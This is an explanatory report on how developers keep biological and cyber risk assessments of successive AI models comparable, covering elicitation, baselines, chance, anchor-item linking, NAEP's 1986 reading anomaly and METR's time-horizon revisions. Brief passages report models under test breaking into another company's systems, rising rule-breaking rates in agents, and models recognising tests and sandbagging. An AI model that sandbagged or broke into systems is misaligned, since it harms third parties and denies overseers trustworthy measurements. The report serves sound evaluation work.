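# Keeping biological and cyber risk assessments comparable from one AI model to the next

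## What is compared when a new model is assessed against the last one?

A domain risk assessment is a judgement of how much an AI model could help someone cause serious harm in one field, such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable available) make these assessments before release, sometimes with outside help. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

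A company assesses a new model to decide whether it is more dangerous than its predecessor and whether it crosses a threshold, a level of capability at which the company's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then finds that the model has crossed a threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for deeper study. The company's leadership can accept or reject the panel's recommendation. Each field has two thresholds. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. In September 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access,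 find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The procedure is still changing. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework, weeks after models under test had broken into another AI company's systems. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. One model may therefore be assessed several times, in several versions.

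### The parts of an assessment

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that a developer should report about a chemical or biological test, and illustrates each with an invented text. The list also describes the parts of an assessment.

The rest of the assessment depends on the threat model, a stated account of who would do harm, with what skills and resources, by what route and to what end. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a few people with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 try to make a dangerous pathogen, and laboratory technique is a major barrier for them. Assessors would therefore look for PhD-level advice on technique, in a form that a beginner can use. The same AI model poses a different risk with a different actor. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of CSIS, a Washington think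 tank, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, staff or materials. The risk depends on which of the missing rungs the AI model supplies.

Nobody can safely test the harmful act itself, so the tasks are stand-ins for it. In a harmless task, the model might have to explain why a yeast culture failed to grow overnight. The invented test in STREAM has 48 questions, each with about six laboratory steps to check for errors.

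A comparison needs to specify the exact model version, because a single product name can cover several systems. Developers often test a near-final snapshot, or a variant that seldom refuses, and then release something slightly different. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers label each version. For a fictional model, "Apex 2.7-pre" could be a near-final version without its safeguards, and "Apex 2.7-post" the version identical to the public release. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), if the version is fixed, a failed replication means that the original claim was wrong or that the method of measuring differed. Otherwise, the model itself may have changed, as GPT-4o did with an unannounced update in April 2025. Six of nine providers publish safety comparisons from one version to the next, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), yet no public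 mechanism ties those evaluations to the system that customers get.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that assessors use to draw out what a model can do. In STREAM's invented results, the same model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% when it has better scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools) and a larger computing budget, and is scored on the best of five attempts. Because someone may later find a better method, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

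A score of 47.3% means little without human scores on the same tasks. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a comparison group of 15 biologists with doctorates who average 62%, working for eight hours with internet access but no AI help, and paid $200 an hour plus bonuses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. That group suits a study of general human ability, but it would be a poor fit for the threat model involving science graduates. Leaving out the comparison group is also a flaw in its own right. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats the adequacy of the human comparison separately from how fully a paper describes its elicitation.

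The grader is the person or program that scores the work. In the STREAM example, a program grades each answer five times and takes the median score. Three microbiologists then grade a random 10% of the answers, and their scores correlate with the program's at about 0.8.

Assessors set thresholds both in policies and on individual tests. A policy threshold describes a capability in words. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. A test threshold is a number, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". In one of STREAM's examples, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it and calls for more testing. The Apex scores come from a separate example, but if one applies the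 same threshold to them, the score under standard elicitation is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability and the score under stronger elicitation is not.

The last item compared is the written judgement, which records what the assessors concluded, which evidence they relied on most and what would have changed their conclusion. STREAM includes an invented example that judges a model to be close to human experts on most dimensions but not beyond them, with a trial on novices as the primary evidence and a multiple-choice test as support. OpenAI describes its threshold decisions as holistic and based on the totality of the evidence. Two panels could read the same scores and disagree, so how assessors judge the evidence also has to stay constant.

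### Kinds of test, and who runs them

Question sets, or benchmarks, are the easiest kind of test to run. An assessor can run them in days and repeat them on every model. But models eventually score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them, which is called saturation, and assessors then have to write a harder one. Putting results from the old and new tests on one scale is called linking, and assessors often do this by keeping some questions, called anchor items, unchanged in both.

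Practical tasks require the model to do something, not just answer questions. The standard cyber version is "capture the flag", where the model breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text. In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model as they see fit. This can turn up things that no question set contains, but it is hard to repeat exactly.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not, to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves their performance. The result can depend heavily on which outcome the trial measures. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, which found no significant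 effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. These results are compatible because the first study assessed written protocols and the second assessed laboratory work.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts assessments by the argument they support. A relative assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment asks whether the model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. A threat simulation runs through a long stretch of an attack scenario, with and without the model. Simulations give the most direct evidence, but they cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, rather than for each release. OpenAI similarly separates "scalable evaluations", which every covered model undergoes,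 from "deep dives", which the advisory group can request. A new model and its predecessor may therefore have only automated results in common, and the best evidence about either may come from a study of another model.

According to the Forum, most frontier developers keep the people who assess a model apart from those who build it, and bring in outside specialists for the more complex work. A standing team is a permanent group, in a company or public institute, that assesses one model after another. A contracted assessor is a person or firm engaged for one assessment or a limited period. Non-profit partners such as METR and SecureBio and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also design and run tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that many different in-house teams and outside evaluators often share the work on a release, under intense time pressure. Each of them knows things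 about how its tests ran that may never appear in the system card. How much of this knowledge survives depends on institutional memory, meaning what an organisation can still use of its past work after the people who did it have left.

### What an observed difference contains

Suppose the old model scored 40% and the new one scores 50%. The ten points have three possible sources:

observed difference = real change in the model + change in the measuring + chance

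In symbols, write each score as X = θ + m + e. Here θ is the model's capability on the scale of the test, m is the amount by which the way of measuring pushes the score up or down, and e is the luck of the particular run. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, subtraction gives

D = X₁ − X₀ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (m₁ − m₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

The developer wants to know θ₁ − θ₀ but observes only D. If assessors measure both models in the same way, and the method favours neither, m₁ equals m₀ and the middle term vanishes, even though nobody knows how large m is. The Forum therefore recommends using the same prompting techniques for both models, testing them at comparable stages of development and repeating runs. If a prompt happens to suit the old model better, the middle term does not vanish, even when assessors use the same prompt for both.

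Chance is the easiest term to estimate, but people still underrate it. STREAM's fictional model has a mean score of 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, or 5.2 points either way. If the previous model's score were independent and equally uncertain, the interval for the difference between the two scores would be 5.2 × √2, or about 7.4 points either way. Chance alone could then explain a measured gain of five points.

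*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) makes a clean comparison between older and newer models, although it measures rule-breaking by AI agents rather than help with attacks. The researchers tested an older and a newer model from each of nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, with the same panel of four judges, so that only the model changed. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. The researchers base their claim of an increase on only two of those four, Grok (up 22.8 percentage points) and GPT (up 14.9), where the 95% interval around the paired difference excludes zero. If a different panel had judged the newer models, it would have been impossible to tell how much of the 14.9-point increase came from the change of judges.

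### Three meanings of "baseline"

In a sentence such as "the model exceeded the baseline", the word "baseline" can mean at least three things. It may mean the reference model, which is the earlier model that assessors compare the new one with. It may also mean the human comparison group, or the counterfactual baseline, which is the tools and information that assessors assume an attacker has without the model.

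Some documents compare a new model with both earlier models and people. Under METR's template *pre frontier safety framework*, a developer may treat a model as safe only if, among other conditions, it scores substantially lower than both the frontier models of early 2024 and human experts on cheap tests of dangerous capabilities.

The counterfactual baseline causes the most trouble because it can be fixed or can change over time. For biology, OpenAI fixes it at unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a new model's uplift includes everything AI has added since then. CSIS would measure what the model adds to the tools an actor already has. Those include the previous model if it is publicly available, in which case only the improvement over that model counts. Both baselines are reasonable, but the same model can look alarming against one and harmless against the other, so an uplift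 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tools the control group could use.

### Thresholds and comparisons

A threshold verdict concerns X₁ alone. OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, for example, does not refer to a previous model. The developer needs m₁ to be small, or at least needs to know its direction, but m₀ is irrelevant. A developer can therefore replace the old test with a better one and reach a sound verdict on the new model without learning how much it improved on the last.

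InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes an OpenAI proposal for capability limits. The limits would rely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

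The requirements are reversed for a comparison, where m may be large but must be the same for both models. An easy multiple-choice test can rank two models correctly without showing whether either could help a novice with laboratory work.

If a developer has found a model safe without safeguards and a new model scores consistently below it, the Forum accepts that the finding can apply to the new model too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar provision. A developer can skip independent external evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark results, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such a model also has lighter publication requirements. A loose comparison would therefore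 let a developer skip the tests that might show the comparison was loose.

Inheriting the old model's assessment works less well when the new model scores higher. The Forum's advice then depends on how far both models are from the threshold. If they are well below it, a modest gain may need no deeper study, but close to it even a small one might. McCaslin and colleagues warn of "ratcheting", where comparison with ever more capable models hides a level of ability that is worrying in itself. For example, if five releases each gain four points on the one before, the total gain is twenty points, but a developer who compares each model only with the previous one will never see a gain larger than four.

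## How can a change in the test look like a change in the model?

Assessors seldom measure a new model in exactly the same way as the last one. In the equation above, every difference in method enters through m₁ − m₀. If that term is positive, the new model appears to have improved more than it has, and the developer may delay its release unnecessarily. If the term is negative, a real gain looks smaller than it is, and a dangerous model may be released without the safeguards it needs.

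### Revised tasks and longer time limits

The simplest case is that someone has edited the test. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* is a guide for users of Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute. Each test has a two-part version label, such as 3-A. The maintainers raise the number when they change something that can affect scores, such as the prompts, the data, the scoring rule or the time limit. They change the letter when they change how users launch the test. A result from version 3-A is therefore comparable with one from 3-B, but perhaps not with one from 4-A.

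The guide's example is MLE-Bench, which tests a model on a series of machine-learning competitions. On 19 February 2026, version 3-A dropped a competition about whales that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each task to six minutes and let users set the processor and memory. Extra time raises scores because a model that used to run out of time can now finish. Anyone who tested GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4 could mistake the effect of the longer limit for a better model.

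In the guide's illustrative figures, GPT-4o scores 90.9% for valid entries on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4, a gain of 4.6 points. Assessors can correct for the change in version by backfilling, or running the old model again on the new version. GPT-4o then scores 92.0%, and the gain shrinks to 3.5 points. Or they can freeze the test and run the new model on the old version. GPT-5 then scores 94.0%, a gain of 3.1 points. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the edit to the test accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent progress. Both remedies require another run, which can be expensive when the test involves long tasks, and backfilling works only while the old model is still available.

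Making the tasks harder lowers scores. Correcting a faulty answer key raises scores if the old key rejected correct work and lowers them if it accepted wrong work. A new human grader may be stricter or more lenient than the last one.

### Elicitation, checkpoints and refusals

Assessors usually get better at drawing out what a model can do, so newer models tend to be tested with better prompts, better tools and a larger budget. This raises their scores. In an invented example in STREAM, stronger elicitation added 16.4 points.

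The number of attempts alone can greatly change the measured success rate. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An assessor who gave the old model one attempt and the new model five could report that the success rate had more than tripled, even if the new model were no better at the task.

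The higher score may still be the right one for judging danger, because an attacker can also try five times. But it is a mistake to credit the whole increase to the new model, because the old one would have scored higher with five tries too. Running the old model with the new methods shows how much of the increase came from the methods and how much from the new model. It may also show that the earlier assessment understated how dangerous the old model was.

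The wording of a question can raise or lower a model's score. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same biology question in several forms to check that the result reflects knowledge and not a reaction to one phrase.

Testing a different checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at another point in its training, can also change the result. The Forum notes that a benchmark may be uninformative about an early-stage model that has not yet been fine-tuned (trained further to follow instructions and do particular kinds of work). An early copy will usually score lower than the finished model, so assessors who compare an early copy of the new model with the finished version of the old one will tend to underestimate the gain.

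Safeguards lower scores too, because most tests count a refusal as a failure. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks but refuses a quarter of them, easy and hard alike. It will score 45%. If a version of its predecessor that never refuses scored 50%, the new model will look weaker although it is ten points stronger. If only the older model had its safeguards on, the new model will look too strong by comparison. Assessors can detect these errors by counting refusals separately from wrong answers, which the Forum also advises.

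### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Test questions sometimes leak into a model's training text. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out, and its score goes up. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. Its successor is no more capable but has memorised the answers to 20 tasks that leaked. It will solve those 20 and 40% of the other 80, for a total of 52.

People also do better on test questions that have been made public. *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* (Stedman, 2009) mentions that in the 1970s scores were higher on questions that the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of what schoolchildren know, had already released. Developers can search their training data for test questions and remove them, but a search for the exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Fresh questions of the same difficulty are a better check. If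 a model does much worse on those than on the old ones, it probably learned some of the old ones in training.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it hasn't seen the questions before. Test tasks often contain giveaways such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a piece of text labelled as the flag to capture. The model might then do deliberately poor work on dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging, and so lower its score. It might also refuse less often because the exercise looks harmless, which would raise its score and overstate how much help a real attacker would get.

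The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. If it recognises a share r of the tasks, solves a share p of those it does not recognise, and solves only a share q of those it does, then

score = (1 − r) × p + r × q

A new model might be able to solve 60% of the tasks but recognise half of them as tests and solve only 30% of that half, which would give it a score of 45%. An older model that can solve 50% and recognises none of them as tests would score 50%. The assessors would wrongly rank the older model as more capable, even though they used the same tasks, prompts and grader for both.

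Rerunning the old model does not help when a model recognizes that it is being tested, so recognition is harder to deal with than a changed time limit. Assessors can read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or compare its results on tasks that look more and less artificial. Neither check is conclusive, since a model can react to a test without mentioning it. The Forum expects that developers may increasingly have to consider capabilities that make the assessment itself less reliable.

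### AI help in the comparison group

The result of an uplift trial can also change because the comparison group, which works without the model, performs differently. Suppose that in one trial 50% of participants with a model complete a task, compared with 20% of those without it. The uplift is 30 percentage points. Two years later, 60% succeed with a newer model, but the comparison group now has free chatbots and 45% of them succeed. The uplift has fallen to 15 points, although participants with the new model did better than participants with the old one.

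AI help in the comparison group therefore lowers measured uplift. Assessors may want it there if their counterfactual baseline includes the AI tools that everyone already has. The fall from 30 to 15 would then not be evidence that models have become less helpful to attackers. Accidental help is a worse problem, for instance when participants break the rules or an ordinary search engine begins to show AI-written answers. Tests that compare a model with human experts have the same weakness. If experts use AI without telling anyone, their scores rise and the model seems further from expert level than it is.

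### What chance can do

Even if the assessors change nothing, two results will differ by luck. Suppose that one model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the next solves 52 of another 100 drawn from the same large pool. The gain is 12 points. Because the samples are independent, the standard error of the gain, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.070

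or 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −2 to 26. These results are compatible with no gain at all, and also with a gain twice as large as the one observed. With 400 tasks for each model and the same percentages, the interval would be half as wide, from about 5 to 19.

There is often a cheaper way to narrow it. Some of the uncertainty arises because one model may happen to get easier tasks than the other. If both models attempt the same 100 tasks, this source of luck largely cancels. Suppose the results are as follows:

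| | New model solves it | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model solves it** | 35 tasks | 5 tasks |
| **Old model fails** | 17 tasks | 43 tasks |

The totals are still 40 and 52. But the models agree on 78 tasks, so the whole gain comes from the 22 on which they differ, where the new model wins 17 and loses 5. The standard error is now

√(17 + 5 − 12² / 100) / 100 ≈ 0.045

and the interval runs from about 3 to 21, which excludes zero. Pairing helps here because the two models mostly find the same tasks easy and the same tasks hard. If their successes were unrelated, one would expect them to differ on about 50 tasks, and the interval would be as wide as before.

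Assessors need the old model's result on every task to do this calculation. A system card that gives only the total of 40% is not enough, so a team that wants to compare its next model this way has to keep the per-task results or run the old model again.

Inspect Evals sets too low a threshold for treating a difference between scores as real. The guide advises users to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise, but the standard error it shows is for a single score. The difference between two independent scores is √2 times as uncertain, as in the earlier STREAM example, so chance alone would produce a difference above the threshold about one time in six. Elsewhere the guide mentions a threshold of just one standard error, which chance would exceed about half the time. Its example gain of 4.6 points has a standard error of about 7.5 if the runs were independent, so chance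 could easily explain the gain even without the longer time limit.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a change in how the test measures. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) had this problem in the 1980s, despite a national sample of about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 1986 reading results were substantially lower than earlier ones among 9- and 17-year-olds and slightly higher among 13-year-olds.

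*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, called the drops "unbelievable". He had reason to doubt them, because the 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did the results in other subjects, and neither commercial test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline. NAEP held back its planned report on reading trends and looked for a cause. Its staff considered the sampling, the statistical procedures, the types of question and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing and might have upset some pupils.

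Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the many changes NAEP had made to the assessment process between the two years. They could not estimate the effect of those changes from the data they had.

The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, and Rothman (1988) reported its findings in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had to answer more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt weak readers most. The panel also doubted the 1984 results, because school reforms may have caused a temporary rise in dropouts, which would have removed weaker 17-year-olds from the sample and raised the average.

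One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed, arguing that the fall was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics (teaching children to read by the sounds of letters). Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain so large a drop in two years.

The 1986 results could not settle the argument because both the pupils and the test had changed. So in 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of pupils. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the reanalysis. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the reanalysis found that reading had declined slightly in all three age groups between 1984 and 1986 and returned to the 1984 level by 1988. The large drops probably appeared because the 1986 test presented the 1984 questions in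 a different context. Chall was right that reading had declined, but the decline was much smaller than the published warnings had suggested.

The edits were minor. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, attributes the drop "in part" to the order and context in which the questions appeared. NAEP's technical documentation page *Context Effects* also mentions "speededness", the extent to which the time limit affects performance. It warns that such changes can produce unacceptably large errors in measurements of small changes over time.

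The first analysis showed a slight gain for 13-year-olds, but the reanalysis showed a slight decline. The new test had apparently made 9- and 17-year-olds look worse and 13-year-olds look better. An edit can likewise have opposite effects on different AI models, so an assessor who finds that a revision lowers the old model's score by five points cannot safely add five points to the new model's score.

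NAEP's next contract required field trials of any new design. The reanalysis recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. It also gave a general rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The officials still left the 1986 results out of their trend report because they did not fully understand them.

### Why assessors cannot simply freeze a test

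Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how NAEP split into two assessments after the anomaly. The main assessment could change with what schools taught, while a separate long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures from one round to the next.

By the end of the 1990s, the frozen test was out of date. Its science section had been written before DNA testing and the Hubble Space Telescope, Stedman writes, and NAEP stopped using it after 1999. Questions can also change in difficulty without anyone editing them. Kolen cites a question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier over those years, presumably because the news covered acid rain heavily, not because pupils had learned more science. A question for an AI model can likewise become easier when people publish more about its subject and that text enters the training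 data.

Tests of AI models become outdated much faster than tests of schoolchildren. Once a model scores 97 out of 100, its successor can gain at most three points, however much more capable it is, so saturation shrinks measured gains towards zero. Leaked questions inflate measured gains, and a question has more chances to leak the more often assessors use it. Older tests can also miss new routes of attack. A test written when models could only answer questions has no tasks in which a model operates software for hours on its own, so even a perfect score doesn't measure that ability.

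Assessors cannot keep elicitation fixed either, because attackers will use the best tools they can get, including ones that appeared after the last assessment. If assessors tested a 2026 model with 2024 scaffolding, they could compare it with 2024 models but would probably underestimate what an attacker could do with it now.

Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, describes the same conflict in education. A test has to change to stay current, but measuring change requires the test to stay the same. NAEP revised its science test so heavily in 2009 that it had to begin a new trend line. Shepard would prefer small, frequent revisions, assuming that comparisons between neighbouring rounds matter more than comparisons across decades. That assumption is riskier for AI, because comparing only neighbouring models allows the ratcheting described earlier.

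Keeping an old test alongside a new one, as NAEP did, costs more and can produce conflicting results. According to Kolen, NAEP's main assessment showed larger relative gains in high-school writing than its trend assessment did. The conflict could be sharper in an AI assessment. Suppose a new model and its predecessor both score 98% on an old multiple-choice biology test, and the new model then solves 60% of some harder practical tasks that its predecessor was never given. The first result is a fair comparison but is almost no help in judging present danger. The second may be enough for a threshold decision, but assessors cannot use it to tell whether the danger has grown until they run the old model on the new tasks or find another way to link the two tests.

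## How can results from an old test and a new one be put on one scale?

The simplest way to connect two tests is to run the old model on the new test, as in the MLE-Bench example. This can show that an apparent drop in capability is actually a gain. Suppose the old model scored 60% on the old test, and the new model scores 58% on a harder replacement. If the old model scores only 45% on the replacement, the new model is 13 points ahead on the same questions.

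The rerun also shows that the old model scores 15 points lower on the harder test. That figure applies only to the old model, since a revision can affect another model differently, as in NAEP's case. If assessors added 15 points to every score on the new test, a model that scored 90% would get an impossible estimate of 105% on the old one.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new coding model, which anyone can download, with three reference models that people could already download. Meta wanted to know whether the new model would add to the biological and cyber risk from existing downloadable models. In the practical cyber tests, every model had ten attempts at each task and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta also ran common benchmarks on the reference models to check that its set-up was not making them perform worse than they should. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag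 challenges, the reference models solved 7, 10 and 11, and the new model solved 10.

Running all the models together still left some problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model that solved 11 challenges, sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the attack, so its score may be too low. A reference model is also useful only if the new test is not too hard for it. On a harder test, none of the four models broke into any of ten practice machines, so Meta could not tell from the scores which was the most capable and could only compare how many of the intermediate steps each one completed.

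### Anchor items and the Rasch model

If the old model is gone, or a full rerun would cost too much, assessors can use the anchor items that the two tests share. The standard method comes from educational testing and starts with the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

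When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and to 88% when two units higher. The curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so this scale never produces a score above 100%.

In the formula, predicted scores depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 0.5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and if assessors analyse two tests separately, the zeros will usually differ. An ability of 1.1 on one test may then be higher or lower than an ability of 0.9 on the other.

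Assessors use the anchor items to find the gap between the zero points of the two scales. Suppose the items' average difficulty is 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The questions are the same, so the scales differ by 0.5, and the assessors add 0.5 to every ability on the new scale. The new model's ability of 1.1 becomes 1.6. If the old model's ability is 0.9, the gain is 0.7, whereas subtracting the unadjusted abilities would give 0.2. On a question that the old model answers correctly half the time, a model with a gain of 0.7 would succeed 67% of the time, compared with 55% for a gain of 0.2.

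The method works only if several models take each test. If only the old model had taken the old test and only the new model had taken the new one, nobody could tell whether a low score on the non-anchor questions came from a weak model or from hard questions. The calculation would then just compare the two models on the anchor items. School tests have thousands of pupils, while an AI assessor may have ten models.

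### Linking error

The correction of 0.5 is itself an estimate. Individual anchor items rarely all shift by the same amount, and with a different selection of anchors the average would have been different. This uncertainty is called linking error. If the shifts have a standard deviation of s across k anchor items, the linking error is roughly s / √k, and it adds to the uncertainty about each model:

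standard error of the gain = √(SE_old² + SE_new² + SE_link²)

Suppose each model's ability has a standard error of 0.15, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6. The 95% interval around the gain of 0.7 then depends on the number of anchors:

| Anchor items | Linking error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Linking error ignored | 0 | 0.28 to 1.12 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 0.24 to 1.16 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.13 to 1.27 |
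| 4 | 0.3 | −0.02 to 1.42 |

With four anchors, the assessors can no longer conclude that the new model is better than the old one. Adding more new questions would not reduce the linking error, because only the anchors connect the scales. The errors also build up with each revision. If assessors revise a test four times, and each link has an independent error of 0.2, the error between the first version and the last is 0.4. Assessors could check the whole chain of links directly by occasionally rerunning a much older model.

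Leaked anchors are a worse problem than too few anchors, because they push the result in one direction. Suppose three of nine anchors have leaked into the newer models' training data and so look 1.5 units easier than they should. The average shift rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and the apparent gain rises from 0.7 to 1.2. The formula for linking error does not correct this, because it covers only chance differences between anchors. Assessors can often spot the problem by checking each anchor separately. Here, three would have shifted by about 2.0 and the others by about 0.5, so the assessors could drop the three. This check can fail if most of the anchors have leaked, because the unleaked ones would then look like the outliers.

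Anchor questions can fail even if they haven't leaked, as NAEP's 1984 reading questions did when they appeared in a new context. Their surroundings, time limit and tools therefore have to stay the same, as well as their wording. If the new test measures a different skill, even perfect anchors connect only the part that has not changed. Multiple-choice questions about viruses may link two multiple-choice tests well, but they cannot show how a model's ability to run laboratory software compares with its predecessor's ability to answer questions.

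### METR's two revisions of its time horizon

METR, the non-profit mentioned earlier, has revised a widely used measure and published values from before and after. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is the time a human expert would need. METR assumes that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

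This is the Rasch formula with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and a slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Unlike in the Rasch example, the difficulty comes from human working times rather than the models' results. In principle, METR doesn't need anchor items, because a two-hour task has the same difficulty in any set of tasks.

In January 2026, METR changed both its tasks and the software that runs them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it dropped 15 of its 170 tasks, edited 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, out of the 33 that had values on the old set. The results for five of them, in minutes, were:

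| Model | Old value | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but the revision changed their values by different percentages, so no single conversion factor could turn the old values into the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 on the old measure and 1.5 times on the new one. Dividing the new value for Opus by the old value for GPT-5 would have given 2.3, which is further from the new ratio than the old ratio was.

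METR also tried to separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the software. With the old tasks and the new software, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 270 minutes. This suggests that changing the software lowered its horizon by 19 minutes and changing the tasks raised it by 50, although chance affected both figures. Among other models, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran with both kinds of software had nearly the same horizons with each.

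The revised measure also implied faster progress, with the horizon of leading models doubling every 131 days since 2023 instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would mean it is now measuring a slightly different quantity. It considers the new set better overall and accepts the break in comparability.

A second revision, on 3 March, changed the statistics. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had penalised steep curves and so made all of them a little too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which exaggerated progress. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Recalculating the horizons required the results of the original attempts, not just the final figures. METR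 still had those results, so it did not need to run any model again.

Horizon estimates for the strongest models are particularly sensitive to small changes in the data, because few tasks are long enough to test these models. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The model's few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it dropped to 50% success at a longer task length.

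The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at the optimisation problems among those tasks, and that a handful of tasks can strongly affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint about the 2025 measurements. Leading models then had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics.

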